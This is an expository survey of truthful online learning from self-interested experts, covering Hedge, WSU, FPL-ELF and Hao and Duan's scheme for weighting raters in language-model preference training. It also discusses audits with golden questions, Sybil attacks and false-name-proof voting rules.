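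Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, used FiveThirtyEight as their motivating example. The website combined many pollsters' figures into one election forecast. It gave more weight to pollsters with good records and published its ratings of them, so a low rating could cost a pollster business. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also mention weather forecasters who report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike unexpected rain.

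### The game

The players are k experts and a learner, which is the system that combines their forecasts. Each of the T rounds has four steps:

1. Each expert forms a belief p about how likely an event is, and reports a probability q, which may differ from p.
2. The learner makes its own forecast. It either averages the reports according to the experts' weights, or picks one expert at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and uses that expert's report.
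3. Everyone sees whether the event happens.
4. The learner calculates each expert's loss from their report and updates the weights.

The learner aims for low regret relative to what the best expert believed, rather than what that expert reported. If regret were measured against the reports, a learner could match the best of them and still forecast badly, because lying had made them all inaccurate.

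### Why the standard update rewards exaggeration

The best-known update is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1997:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The learning rate, η, sets how strongly one round affects the weights. With honest experts, Hedge keeps regret to the order of √(T ln k). It also seems to give experts no reason to lie if the loss is the Brier score, since an expert minimises their expected score by stating their true belief.

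Suppose η is 1 and an expert believes an event has probability 0.8. An honest report gives a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so Hedge multiplies the expert's weight by 0.961 or 0.527. The expected multiplier is 0.874. If the expert instead reports 0.9, which is close to the best possible report, the multipliers are 0.990 and 0.445, and the expected multiplier rises to 0.881.

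The exaggeration raises the expert's expected loss from 0.16 to 0.17, but it also raises the expected multiplier, because the exponential curve flattens as losses grow. Near zero loss, the multiplier falls by almost one unit per unit of loss, but between losses of 0.64 and 0.81 it falls by only about half a unit. The expert therefore accepts a larger loss when wrong in exchange for a smaller one when right.

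A lower learning rate makes the curve straighter over the range of possible losses. When η is 0.1, the expert's best report is 0.81.

### An update that is linear in the loss

The learner can remove the curve altogether:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The expected multiplier is now 1 minus η times the expected loss, so an expert maximises their expected weight by minimising their expected loss. Under the Brier score, they do this by reporting their true belief. With η at 0.5, the expert who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a multiplier of 0.92 from reporting 0.8 and 0.915 from reporting 0.9.

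Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove more generally that if experts care about their expected weight, an update is truthful exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule. Hedge isn't truthful because the exponential of a Brier score isn't proper, even though the Brier score is. The linear update is truthful, and theorists had been using it for years without thinking about incentives. For squared loss, the learner therefore loses nothing in this model by using a truthful update.

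Absolute loss, the distance between the report and the outcome, is harder. It mattered to Roughgarden and Schrijvers because FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by a loss of this kind. An expert who believes an event has probability 0.8 has an expected absolute loss of 0.32 if they report 0.8, but only 0.20 if they report 1. Experts therefore round their beliefs to 0 or 1. In one example, an expert whose belief is 0.49 reports 0 and another whose belief is 1 reports 1. Together their beliefs clearly favour the event, but the reports the learner receives are tied.

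The learner can keep experts honest by updating their weights with a proper score instead, but then the weights no longer track the loss that the learner wants to minimise. Suppose one expert always reports 0.5, while another reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time. Both have an average absolute loss of 0.5. Under the Brier score, the first loses 0.25 per round and the second loses 0.5, so the first gains relative weight even though the two are equally good by the learner's measure. If the first expert then becomes confident and wrong, the learner will be wrong too. Roughgarden and Schrijvers build their worst cases around this pattern.

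The table gives the learner's long-run absolute loss in the worst case, as a multiple of the best expert's true loss.

| Experts and update | Learner must choose 0 or 1 | Learner may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest experts, standard update | At most 2 | 1 |
| Self-interested experts, standard update | At least 4 | Above 1 |
| Self-interested experts, best truthful update in the paper | Above 2, at most 3.41 | Above 1, at most 2.62 |

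The figure of 4 comes from a game in which one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's choice. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while the better expert's report is wrong in at most half of them. Both experts round their beliefs, so the learner can't see that each expert is certain when their report is right and close to 0.5 when it is wrong. The better expert's true loss is therefore at most about T/4, a quarter of the learner's.

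Because every multiple in the bottom two rows is above 1, regret grows in proportion to T. A learner can't avoid this by letting experts lie and correcting for it. In many mechanism design problems, the designer can replace a rule that invites lying with a truthful one that has the same result, so it is enough to study truthful rules. That argument fails here because a report affects both the expert's weight and the current forecast. Under mild conditions on how reports depend on beliefs, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove directly that updates that invite lying also have regret that doesn't vanish.

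Their simulations are more encouraging for the truthful methods. Ten experts switched at random between a well-informed state and a misleading one, and those facing the standard update rounded their beliefs. After 10,000 rounds, the truthful methods' loss was about 1.02 times the best expert's, while the standard method's was between 1.15 and 1.2 times. After 200,000 rounds, the figures were about 1.003 and 1.14. The truthful methods' worst case requires a carefully arranged sequence of events, but rounding hurt the standard method even on fairly ordinary data.

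### When influence is a share

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants a high weight, regardless of the other experts' weights. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that reputation is relative. Doubling every expert's weight would not change anyone's influence, so an expert should care about their share of the total weight.

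This change brings back the incentive to lie, even with squared loss and the linear update. Suppose an expert believes an event has a probability of 0.5, everyone else reports 0, and all weights are equal. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the expert's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The expert therefore gains more from being accurate when the event happens, and reports a probability above 0.5. With three experts and η at 0.5, the best report is about 0.53. In a very large crowd it approaches 0.67, because the event would roughly halve the total weight.

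Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in wagering mechanisms, in which people stake money on their forecasts and then divide the pool according to accuracy. In their version, the experts stake influence. Write s for an expert's current share and "average loss" for the average over all experts, weighted by their shares. The Weighted-Score Update, or WSU, is:

new share = s × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

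An expert gains influence by doing better than the average and loses it by doing worse. Suppose three experts start with a third each and have losses of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, which average 0.31. With η at 0.5, their new shares are 37.8%, 34.3% and 27.8%. These add up to 100% apart from rounding, so the learner never has to rescale the weights, the step that caused the trouble. An expert's own loss also raises the average, but by a smaller amount, so their new share still falls linearly as their loss rises. An expert who wants to maximise their expected share in the next round therefore does best by reporting honestly.

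The learning rate corresponds to the fraction of their influence that each expert stakes. If experts staked all of it, one bad round could leave a good expert with almost no influence, and the expert would then need a long time to recover.

The regret bound follows from the fact that nobody's share can exceed 1. The best expert starts with a share of 1/k, so it can grow by a factor of at most k over the whole game. (An equal start also favours a person who registers twice.) Whenever the learner does worse than the best expert, that expert's share grows, so this can't happen too often or by too much. Taking logarithms gives

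regret ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT

Setting η to √(ln k / T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2√(T ln k). With ten experts, the bound is about 96 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the per-round bound falls to about 0.01. For losses in general, no algorithm can improve on this rate, even with honest experts.

Squared loss is an exception. A learner that averages honest reports with Hedge can keep its regret to the order of ln k, however long the game lasts. Hedge achieves this with a learning rate that stays fixed as the game gets longer, so the incentive to exaggerate doesn't fade. With the learning rate η fixed at 0.5, an expert who believes an event has probability 0.8 and wants to maximise their expected weight would report 0.85 in every round. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful algorithm can match Hedge's regret bound.

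### Seeing one report per round

A learner that can consult only one expert per round has to estimate the losses of the others. The usual method divides the consulted expert's loss by the probability of picking that expert and sets all other losses to zero. These estimates are correct on average, so they preserve the incentive to be honest, but a single estimate can be so large that it pushes an expert's share below zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore have the learner pick an expert uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds, which guarantees every expert a minimum chance of selection.

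Freeman and colleagues bound the regret of this method, WSU-UX, by 2(4T)^(2/3) (k ln k)^(1/3). With ten experts, this bound is larger than T, and so guarantees nothing, until the game has lasted almost 3,000 rounds. EXP3, the standard method for honest experts, has regret of order √(Tk ln k). Freeman and colleagues thought a better analysis might close the gap, but *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that WSU-UX can have regret of order T^(2/3) in the worst case however the designer sets its parameters.

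In tests on real forecasts, the truthful methods lost less performance than these bounds allow. Freeman and colleagues used data from two seasons of a FiveThirtyEight contest in which members of the public gave probabilities for 267 American football games. Given the same forecasts, WSU performed almost identically to the ordinary linear update, and WSU-UX only slightly worse than EXP3. Hedge did better than WSU, as the theory for squared loss predicts.

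These tests measured how much using a truthful update reduces performance when the forecasts are fixed. They couldn't show whether the update makes people more honest, because the forecasters never interacted with it. The contest also had a public leaderboard, so some forecasters may already have been reporting probabilities strategically.

### Experts who plan ahead

Under WSU, honesty is the best strategy for an expert who cares only about their influence in the next round, but an expert who cares about their influence several rounds later can still gain by lying.

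Freeman and colleagues prove this with two experts who start with equal shares. One believes the probability is 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, and the other reports 0.4 and then 0. The first expert expects to do better than their rival in the second round. Under WSU, the influence they expect to gain from this is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is their share at the start of that round. This is highest when the shares are equal. A large change in the shares in the first round would reduce the expected gain in the second, so the expert limits the change by reporting slightly less than 0.7.

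The incentive is tiny when η is 0.5, since the expert's best first report, about 0.694, raises their expected final share by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues didn't establish whether the incentive is larger in other situations. They identified a method, ELF-X, that is exactly truthful for forward-looking experts, but they could show only in experiments that its regret per round diminishes.

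*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) supplied the missing proof for a related method, FPL-ELF. Earlier work by Frongillo and colleagues had covered far-sighted experts, but it guaranteed only approximate truthfulness and used a weaker definition of honesty, in which experts have beliefs about the events but not about each other's reports.

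FPL-ELF replaces weights with lotteries. Before each new round, the learner does the following:

1. For every past round, it draws one expert at random as the candidate.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, using the candidate's loss in that past round.
3. It follows the expert with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

The learner repeats all the old lotteries every time, which the proof of truthfulness requires.

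Planning ahead no longer helps. If the results of all the other lotteries are held fixed, an expert's report in this round can affect only their own chance of getting this round's penalty point. Avoiding the point can never make them less likely to have the fewest points, whether the learner counts them next week or in a year. The chance of getting the point rises linearly with the expert's loss, so an honest report now is best for every future round.

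| Method | Honesty is best for experts who look | Reports seen per round | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | One round ahead | All | 2√(T ln k) |
| WSU-UX | One round ahead | One | 2(4T)^(2/3) (k ln k)^(1/3) |
| FPL-ELF | Any distance ahead | All | Order of √(Tk) log T |
| FPL-ELF-ε | Any distance ahead | One | Order of T^(2/3) k^(1/3) log T |

The bounds for the FPL methods require at least as many rounds as experts. For a large pool, the most important difference is that FPL-ELF's bound grows with √k instead of √(ln k), because each lottery uses only one expert's loss. Going from 10 experts to 1,000 multiplies √k by 10, but √(ln k) by only 1.7. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the obvious improvement, a separate lottery for every expert in every round, isn't truthful even with two experts and two rounds. They conjecture that every exactly truthful method must have regret of at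 least order √(Tk) when experts plan ahead.

When reports are expensive, a learner using FPL-ELF can consult only two experts per round, the one it follows and another chosen at random, and keep almost the same bound. This works because FPL-ELF needs only one candidate's loss from each round.

On this evidence, exact honesty from far-sighted experts does not seem worth the loss in performance for most platforms. In Freeman and colleagues' football experiments, ELF-X had higher regret than WSU, especially with many experts. They also expected WSU to be the better choice in practice, even for experts who plan ahead. The case for a lottery would be stronger if someone found a situation in which WSU gives such experts a substantial reason to lie.

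### Experts who learn about their rivals

For the guarantee to hold for far-sighted experts, Komiyama and colleagues also assume belief independence, which means that each expert regards the events and the other experts' reports as independent from one round to the next.

Without this assumption, honest reporting may not be an expert's best strategy. Suppose an expert has one rival and thinks that if the rival does badly in the first round, the rival will do badly in every later round too. If the rival starts well, the expert has no chance of overtaking them, so the expert's first report matters only if the rival starts badly. The expert should therefore report the probability of the event given that the rival does badly, which may differ from the expert's overall belief. For instance, if the rival has reported 0.9, the rival does badly if the event doesn't happen, so the expert should report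 a low probability.

This assumption is demanding because anyone who judges rivals by their records expects past errors to help predict future ones, and so violates it. Komiyama and colleagues also assume that the events and the experts' beliefs are fixed before the game starts. But in online preference learning, reports can change which events the experts later have beliefs about.

### Why outcomes and motives matter

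The theory shows that honesty and vanishing regret are compatible when the learner observes outcomes and scores reports with a proper loss, and the experts want weight. Hao and Duan apply this idea to raters of language models.

Without an outcome, the learner has to score reports against something else, which experts then try to predict. If a platform scored each report by its squared distance from the average of a large crowd's reports, an expert whose own estimate was 0.8 but who expected an average of 0.5 would do best by reporting about 0.5. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing on sites such as Mechanical Turk has no equivalent of the road sensors they rely on.

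The motive matters even when there is an outcome to score reports against. Suppose a resident wants a navigation app to forecast a high probability of congestion on their street, so that it sends drivers elsewhere. The app averages reports weighted by influence, and updates each person's share of influence by WSU with η = 0.05. The resident has a 20% share. If they believe the probability of congestion is 0.8 but report 1, the forecast rises by 4 percentage points, while their expected share falls by only 0.03 percentage points. After 100 rounds of this, their share would fall to about 17%, assuming their honest reports would have been as accurate as everyone else's.

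When the learning rate is low, an expert loses little influence by telling this kind of lie, and the rate needed for the regret bound falls as the game gets longer. The bound still limits the damage, because it holds whatever the other experts report. If at least one accurate expert stays honest, the learner's average loss eventually comes close to that expert's or falls below it. But this could take thousands of rounds, and a resident who only wants quiet streets this summer has no reason to care about the influence they will have lost by then.

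## Weighting raters by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan use the linear update from this forecasting theory in a training loop for language models. In their 2024 paper, the outcomes come from customers, while in the 2026 version they come from road sensors and radio logs. In both, they claim that the mechanism keeps raters honest and that its regret grows no faster than √T. Both claims follow from their assumptions when every rater reports in every round, but it is less clear that the assumptions describe the people who rate language models.

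### One round of training

Each round has the three stages of the weekly loop described earlier: reports, training on the weighted averages, and reweighting. To reweight the raters, the platform records 1 for each pair in the batch if the first answer proved better and 0 if the second did.

All weights start at 1, and the update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

where the error is the distance between report and outcome, and the mean covers all the pairs in the batch. The step size, α, plays the role of the learning rate η in the forecasting schemes.

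If three raters report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a pair, the average is 0.6. A natural way to train on this is to count the pair as 60% of a win for the first answer and 40% of a win for the second, though the DPO formula in the papers doesn't show this step. If the first answer proves better and α is 0.1, the raters' weights become 0.999, 0.984 and 0.951. The same three reports would then have a weighted average of 0.605 in the next round. Weights can only fall, and training depends on how fast they fall relative to each other.

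The mechanism adds almost no overhead to training. Hao and Duan calculate that 50 raters who each judge 20 pairs would upload a total of about 4 kilobytes per round.

### Why honesty maximises weight

A rater in this model wants to maximize the sum of their weights over all T rounds. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed in 2017 that an honest report gives the highest expected multiplier in any one round. Each round's multiplier also carries over into every later weight, so a rater who lowers it has less weight in all the remaining rounds.

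Hao and Duan extend the argument to the whole sequence, but this works only if outcomes are independent from one round to the next. Suppose a rater thinks that congestion today would mean roadworks had started, and that their reports would then be unusually accurate for months. Today's multiplier matters more to them if there is congestion, because those accurate reports would give them more weight to multiply. They therefore gain by reporting a probability of congestion slightly above their belief.

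The proof also covers raters who value any increasing function of their expected total weight. It doesn't cover raters who care how their weight changes over time. Hao and Duan explain that this case is difficult because each report changes the distribution of all later weights. One such rater is a worker who loses access to jobs when their rating drops below a cutoff. Cutoffs reward gambling, as in the earlier case where overstating a belief of 0.6 doubled the rater's expected weight.

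### The regret bound

The proof tracks the raters' total weight, which starts at N, the number of raters. L is the raters' weighted average loss, summed over all rounds, and L* is the total loss of the best single rater.

1. In each round, the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 minus α times the weighted average loss. After T rounds, it is therefore at most N × e^(−αL).
2. The total is at least as large as the best rater's own weight. If α is below 1/2, that weight is at least e^(−αL* − α²T).
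3. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/α + αT.
4. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so the platform's own loss is at most L.

Hao and Duan use a slightly looser version of the first step, which turns αT into 9αT/8. They then set α to (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ 3√(T ln N / 2)

With ten raters and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 102, compared with 96 for the WSU update of Freeman and colleagues. With five raters, the bound falls below 0.05 per round only after about 2,900 rounds, which is more than 55 years if each round takes a week. After 20 rounds it is 0.6 per round, which is too weak to be useful because someone who always reports 0.5 loses only 0.25 per round.

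These are worst-case figures. Suppose one of five raters is always right and certain, the other four are always wrong and certain, and all five are honest. Over 100 rounds, α is 0.12, and the accurate rater holds half the total weight after about 11 rounds. The platform's total regret is about 7, compared with a bound of 27.

### Averages, medians and estimated reliability

The same five raters illustrate Hao and Duan's objections to the alternatives. Their proofs use cases much like this one, in which one rater is always right and the rest mislead the platform.

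| Method | Regret after 100 rounds in the example | Fault that Hao and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 64 | Regret can grow like T |
| Median | 100 | Regret can grow like T |
| Expectation-maximisation (EM) | 100 | Regret can grow like T, and raters gain by lying |
| Hedge | About 7 | Raters gain by lying |
| Hao and Duan's update | About 7 | |

Equal weights fail because the accurate rater never gets more than a fifth of the influence. A weight-seeking rater has no reason to lie under equal weights, since nothing they report can change their weight. Hao and Duan mention, as motivation, users who give a 0 or a 10 to pull a rating toward their own view. These users are steering raters.

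On the median, the two papers disagree. In 2024, Hao and Duan called it untruthful. They assumed that a rater has weight only when the platform picks their report as the median. Suppose three raters believe 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If honest, only the middle one is ever picked, so the other two do better by reporting 0.6 as well and sharing the chance. Any number would serve as the common report, including one that nobody believes. (The proof shows that such agreement is stable once raters reach it, but not that they will reach it.)

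In 2026, Hao and Duan instead show that the median's regret can grow linearly with T even if everyone is honest. They cite Moulin's result that the median is truthful for people with single-peaked preferences, but their conclusion lists it among the untruthful methods. The two claims differ because Moulin's voters want a result close to their own opinion, while the raters in the 2024 paper want the platform to pick them. The median therefore deters steering but doesn't reward accuracy, and Hao and Duan's update does the reverse.

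EM, which estimates reliability from agreement between raters, does worse on both counts. Suppose it starts by assuming that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and four of them have chosen answer A. With a uniform prior over reliability, EM estimates the fifth rater's reliability at 0.66 if they choose A and 0.36 if they choose B. So even a rater who is sure that B is right gains weight by choosing A. Cleo, the cyclist whose score fell because she disagreed with two drivers, could have raised it by choosing the same answers as them, but the platform would then have lost its only evidence that anyone disagreed.

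Hedge doesn't make honest reporting optimal, because the exponential of a Brier score isn't a proper scoring rule, but in this setting experts gain only by misreporting slightly. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a proof that, under a form of Hedge, the best reports for experts who care about their future influence are always within order 1/√T of their beliefs, where T is the number of rounds.

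That result means the lies get smaller as the game gets longer, and Hedge's regret still grows only like √T. Compared with Hedge, Hao and Duan's update makes raters exactly honest but doesn't improve the rate of learning.

### Newcomers, faulty checks and single reports

The 2026 paper adds two guarantees to the main mechanism. One concerns a new rater who starts with less weight than an established one but is more accurate. The newcomer's expected weight overtakes the other's within

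ln(established weight / new weight) / (α × accuracy gap)

rounds, where the gap is the smallest difference between their expected losses in any round. Hao and Duan describe this as quick adaptation because the starting disadvantage enters only through its logarithm. But α is small when T is large. With five raters and 1,000 planned rounds, a newcomer who starts with a fifth of the other's weight and has an accuracy gap of 0.1 may need 426 rounds, or about eight years of weekly updates. The platform could start newcomers at 1 instead, but since everyone else's weight has been falling, this would reward people for opening fresh accounts.

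The other guarantee allows for mistakes in the recorded outcomes. Suppose a sensor gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, at random. A rater who believes the probability of congestion is 0.9 should expect the sensor to show congestion with probability 0.86, so their best report is 0.86. If the error rate is ε, the best report is never more than ε from the rater's belief, and the platform's regret per round rises by at most 2ε. With 5% errors, the increase is at most 0.1, which is large compared with the 0.25 that a permanently undecided rater loses. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of the reports and of each other.

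Hao and Duan also propose a version for platforms that can collect only one rater's report per round. The platform picks a rater at random, with probability proportional to the rater's weight, and updates only that rater's weight. Every weight has a minimum, β, so that the platform keeps trying the other raters. They claim regret of at most 2√(7NT ln N), which would grow more slowly with T than the T^(2/3) bound for WSU-UX, the comparable method from forecasting.

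The proof doesn't establish the claimed limit on regret. One step replaces 1/N with 2β/N as an upper bound, which is valid only if β is at least 1/2, but the method sets β close to zero in a long game. The floor on weights is also a problem, because even the best rater's weight keeps falling if they make errors. Suppose the best of five raters loses 0.16 per round and the others lose 0.25. Over a million rounds, Hao and Duan's formulas set β at about 0.002. By round 300,000, every weight is almost at the floor, and the platform picks raters nearly uniformly from then on. By a rough calculation, its regret exceeds 50,000 by the end, while the claimed limit is about 15,000.

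### Simulated raters and radio receivers

No people took part in any of the experiments. In the 2024 paper, Hao and Duan used summaries of Reddit posts as the task but generated both the raters' preferences and the "true" preferences at random. With five raters, 50 pairs per round and 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, regret per round fell over time under their update but not under averaging or the median.

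The first tests in the 2026 paper also used synthetic data. One of five raters was always within 0.1 of the outcome, and one was about 0.5 away. The other three were further away, so they did worse than someone who always reported 0.5. After 500 rounds, the best rater held over 90% of the weight. When only one rater reported per round, the best rater's chance of selection reached almost 80% after 2,500 rounds. This rater's average loss was about 0.003, so their weight hardly fell, and the test couldn't reveal the problem with the floor.

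In a comparison with 50 raters, regret per round fell under Hao and Duan's update but not under Hedge. Self-interested lies would be too small to explain this result. The simulation used the same step size for both methods and averaged errors over 20 pairs. With those settings and 500 rounds, a rater under Hedge whose true belief is 0.8, and who treats the 20 outcomes as independent, would gain most by reporting about 0.8004. Hao and Duan don't say how they generated the misreports, but the simulated raters must have lied far more than was in their interest, or something else must have kept Hedge's regret high.

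In their most realistic test, Hao and Duan trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data came from five radio receivers that recorded about 500,000 transmissions over four WiFi channels. The raters' beliefs were estimates based on the receivers' local measurements. In each of 20 rounds, the model trained on 20,000 items and was then tested on 5,000. Hao and Duan's update had the highest win rate at all four model sizes they tried, ahead of the median, EM, Hedge and two more recent methods. It still led with 15 and 25 raters, although its win rate fell somewhat because 20 rounds left less time to find the best raters in a larger group.

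A channel is either busy or idle, so every item in this test had a checkable answer. The win rate is the share of test items that the tuned model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong. It leaves out items that training made worse, so a model that corrected 30% of the answers and made 40% wrong would still score 30%. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, which is training directly on the right answers. The platform in this setup has the right answer to every item by the end of each round, so it could train on them one round late. Raters add something only if the language model must be trained before the answers are available, or if the platform can check just a sample.

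### Raters who want a share, or a different model

Freeman and colleagues' objection to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, that a rater's influence is a share of the total weight, applies here too. In their example, an expert believes 0.5 and everyone else reports 0. With three raters and Hao and Duan's step size for 100 rounds, the expert does best by reporting about 0.508. This incentive to misreport is very small, and a platform could remove it for the next round's share by switching to WSU, which has a similar regret bound.

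Steering is a more serious problem. The 2024 paper starts with raters who want to pull the result toward their own preferences, assumes that they therefore want a large weight, and then treats weight as their only goal. But a rater who steers, like the resident who exaggerated the congestion on their street, may accept a smaller weight in order to move the result.

Suppose two raters take part for 100 rounds, so α is 0.078, and the first answer proves better 80% of the time. One rater always reports 0.5. The other knows the true rate but wants the model to favour the first answer as strongly as possible. If the second rater honestly reports 0.8, the weighted average is 0.65 in the first round and, using expected weights, about 0.70 in the last. If the second rater always reports 1, the average is 0.75 in the first round and about 0.80 in the last. The mechanism never corrects for this lie,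 which raises the average by about 0.1 throughout.

In this case the lie improves the forecast, because it offsets the other rater's ignorance. But suppose the other rater also knows the true rate and reports 0.8. The lie then raises the average from the correct 0.80 to 0.90 in the first round. In the last round the average is still 0.88, because the liar's share of the weight has fallen only from 50% to 42%. For that share to fall to 10% by the end, the platform would have to plan for about 4,900 rounds.

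A rater who lies about only one pair in 20 would lose even less weight, because the update uses the mean error over the batch and the penalty is therefore a twentieth as large. After 100 rounds, their share of the weight is 49.6%, and the average for the pair they care about is still 0.90.

### When no single rater is the best one

Hao and Duan aim to identify the most accurate rater, give that person the largest weight and let the weights of inaccurate raters vanish. One weight per person is crude even for questions about congestion, because a driver may know the northern suburbs well and the centre badly. Hao and Duan leave for future work the case where raters can observe only some of the prompts.

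Favoring the most accurate raters is a doubtful aim for questions of value. Suppose 60% of customers want an answer about driving charges to open with air quality and 40% want it to open with the cost to drivers. If the platform records each customer's choice as the outcome, the most accurate rater is someone who always reports 0.6, whatever they think about the charge. A rater who reports their own firm preference for opening with the cost to drivers loses weight, although 40% of customers share that preference. The platform eventually gives most of the weight to whoever best predicts the average customer.

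On such questions, a platform might do better with pooled training, which needs no outcome but can count a mild preference as much as an intense one. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled training is truthful in their setting if raters always click on the answer they prefer. They add that the trained model stays close to this truthful limit if raters have decisive preferences on every question it will later be asked.

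### Substitutes for a verified outcome

When there is no sensor, the 2024 paper relies on customers, but in practice a customer usually sees only one of the two answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the contract between a company and its annotators and identifies another difficulty.

*How Humans Help LLMs* points out that a preference typically has no true label, and that the model's later performance is an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of what any one annotator contributed. If customers become less satisfied in a week when 50 raters judged 20 pairs each, the platform can't tell which of the 1,000 reports caused the drop.

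Customers' choices can also be biased in a consistent direction, which the guarantee for faulty sensors doesn't cover. If customers tend to prefer answers that flatter them, a rater who wants more weight will learn to predict that they'll choose the flattering answer, and a rater who marks flattery down will lose influence. Some customers may also be campaigners themselves.

The platform could instead audit a random sample of pairs, having trusted experts decide which answer is better. If raters can't tell which pairs the experts will check, the expected error on the sample is the same as on the whole batch, so a rater who wants more weight should still report honestly. Auditing more of the contested pairs would also increase the weight a rater can expect to lose by lying selectively. Auditing works well for facts that are expensive to establish. But on questions of values, it replaces the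 truth with the auditors' opinion, and raters who want weight will try to guess what the auditors think.

Audits are also less informative when the people being audited adapt to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a company that checks n of an annotator's answers and pays a bonus if the estimated quality passes a test.

 

In an ordinary statistical test, errors become exponentially rarer as the number of checked answers, n, grows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* finds that the rate is only of order 1/√(n log n) when the annotator is strategic, so checking 400 answers instead of 100 improves the test by a factor of about 2.3.

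The golden questions of the title are items whose answers the company already knows, mixed in with ordinary ones. Under the theory, the company should choose questions that have highly certain answers and look like normal items. In an experiment with human preference data, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the standard attention check, which tells people to give a particular response.

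Golden questions work well against raters who click without reading, and they could supply some of the outcomes that Hao and Duan's update requires. But they do little to prevent steering, because a usable check must have a certain answer, and few campaigners have a reason to lie about such items. For example, if a platform asked which of two answers states the current driving charge correctly, a campaigner would gladly choose the right one.

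## One person, many accounts

The rules described so far count accounts, so they work as intended only if each account belongs to a different person. On a platform where anyone can sign up with an email address, one person may hold several accounts. John Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that without a central authority to certify identities, a large network can almost never prevent one participant from posing as many.

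Economists encountered the same problem in auctions. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara introduced this property in 2004 for rules that assign goods and charge for them, according to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025).

The payment rule that Sun and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning is truthful but fails this test. Suppose two raters each value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while a third values B at 1 and A at 0. To win with a single account, the third rater would have to claim to represent more than two people and pay 2, the value the others lose. If the third rater instead opens four accounts and reports a value of 1 for B from each, B wins by 4 to 2. B would still win by 3 to 2 without any one of those accounts, so no single account changes the result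 and the rater pays nothing.

Strategyproofness doesn't rule out gaining influence by opening extra accounts, because it only compares an honest report with a false one from the same account. Group strategyproofness doesn't rule it out either, because it covers a fixed set of real people who misreport together, and opening accounts also changes how many reports the rule receives. For example, the median of favourite points on a line is group strategyproof, but extra accounts can still move it.

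Duplicated answers are a separate problem. A dataset can contain ten near-identical copies of one answer even if every rater has a single account, and the copies affect a Borda count because they change which alternatives the other answers are compared with. A developer can find the copies by comparing texts, but that won't reveal that two accounts share an owner.

### What false-name-proof rules give up

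Bonifacio and Fioravanti study a weaker version of the property, which requires only that nobody gain by casting the same vote repeatedly. Their example is someone who keeps refreshing a web page and choosing the same option. They combine it with participation, the requirement that nobody do better by not voting.

Together, the two requirements make it irrelevant how many voters share a ranking. Suppose a second voter with the same ranking as Dana joins an election. If the new result were better for Dana, she would have had a reason to cast that second vote herself. If it were worse for her, it would also be worse for the newcomer, who would have had a reason to stay away. So when no voter is indifferent between two outcomes, the result must stay the same. This means that 99 raters with one ranking and one rater with another must get the same result as one rater with the first ranking and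 99 with the second.

Such a rule can't treat all the answers alike unless it uses chance, since it has no basis for choosing between two raters who disagree. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) worked out which rules are possible with chance under the stronger version of the property, where the extra votes may differ from each other. Each of these rules picks an answer at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two answers at random and chooses the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

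So if 1,000 raters all prefer A to B, and these are the only two answers, the rule can choose A for certain. If one rater switches to B, the chance of A drops to a half. The five raters with private favourites and a shared second choice disagree about every pair of answers, so each of the six answers wins with probability 1/6, just as if nobody had asked them. Their expected total is then about a third of what the balanced overview would give them.

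Restricting preferences helps less with false-name-proofness than it did with strategyproofness. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, considered the choice of a point on a line when preferences are single-peaked. The efficient, false-name-proof rules that treat all participants alike use a default point that the designer fixes in advance. They pick the default if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise the report nearest to it. Suppose the default slant for an answer about driving charges is 0, 99 raters want a slant of 1 and one wants −1. The rule picks 0, which is a total distance of 100 from the raters' favourites, while the median would be 1, with a total distance of 2.

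*Characterization of False-name-proof Facility Location Mechanisms*, a Japanese journal article by the same researchers on the same problem, shows that every false-name-proof rule in this setting is also group strategyproof. The reverse isn't true, since the median is group strategyproof but not false-name-proof.

A similar result, which Bonifacio and Fioravanti attribute to Fioravanti and Massó (2024), holds when raters judge each feature independently of the others. If a rule is strategyproof, false-name-proof and able to produce every combination of features, it must include each feature either when at least one rater wants it or only when all of them do. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues in effect takes a majority vote on each feature, so it can't meet all three conditions. A rule that meets them would let any one person impose humour on everyone or let any one person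 forbid it.

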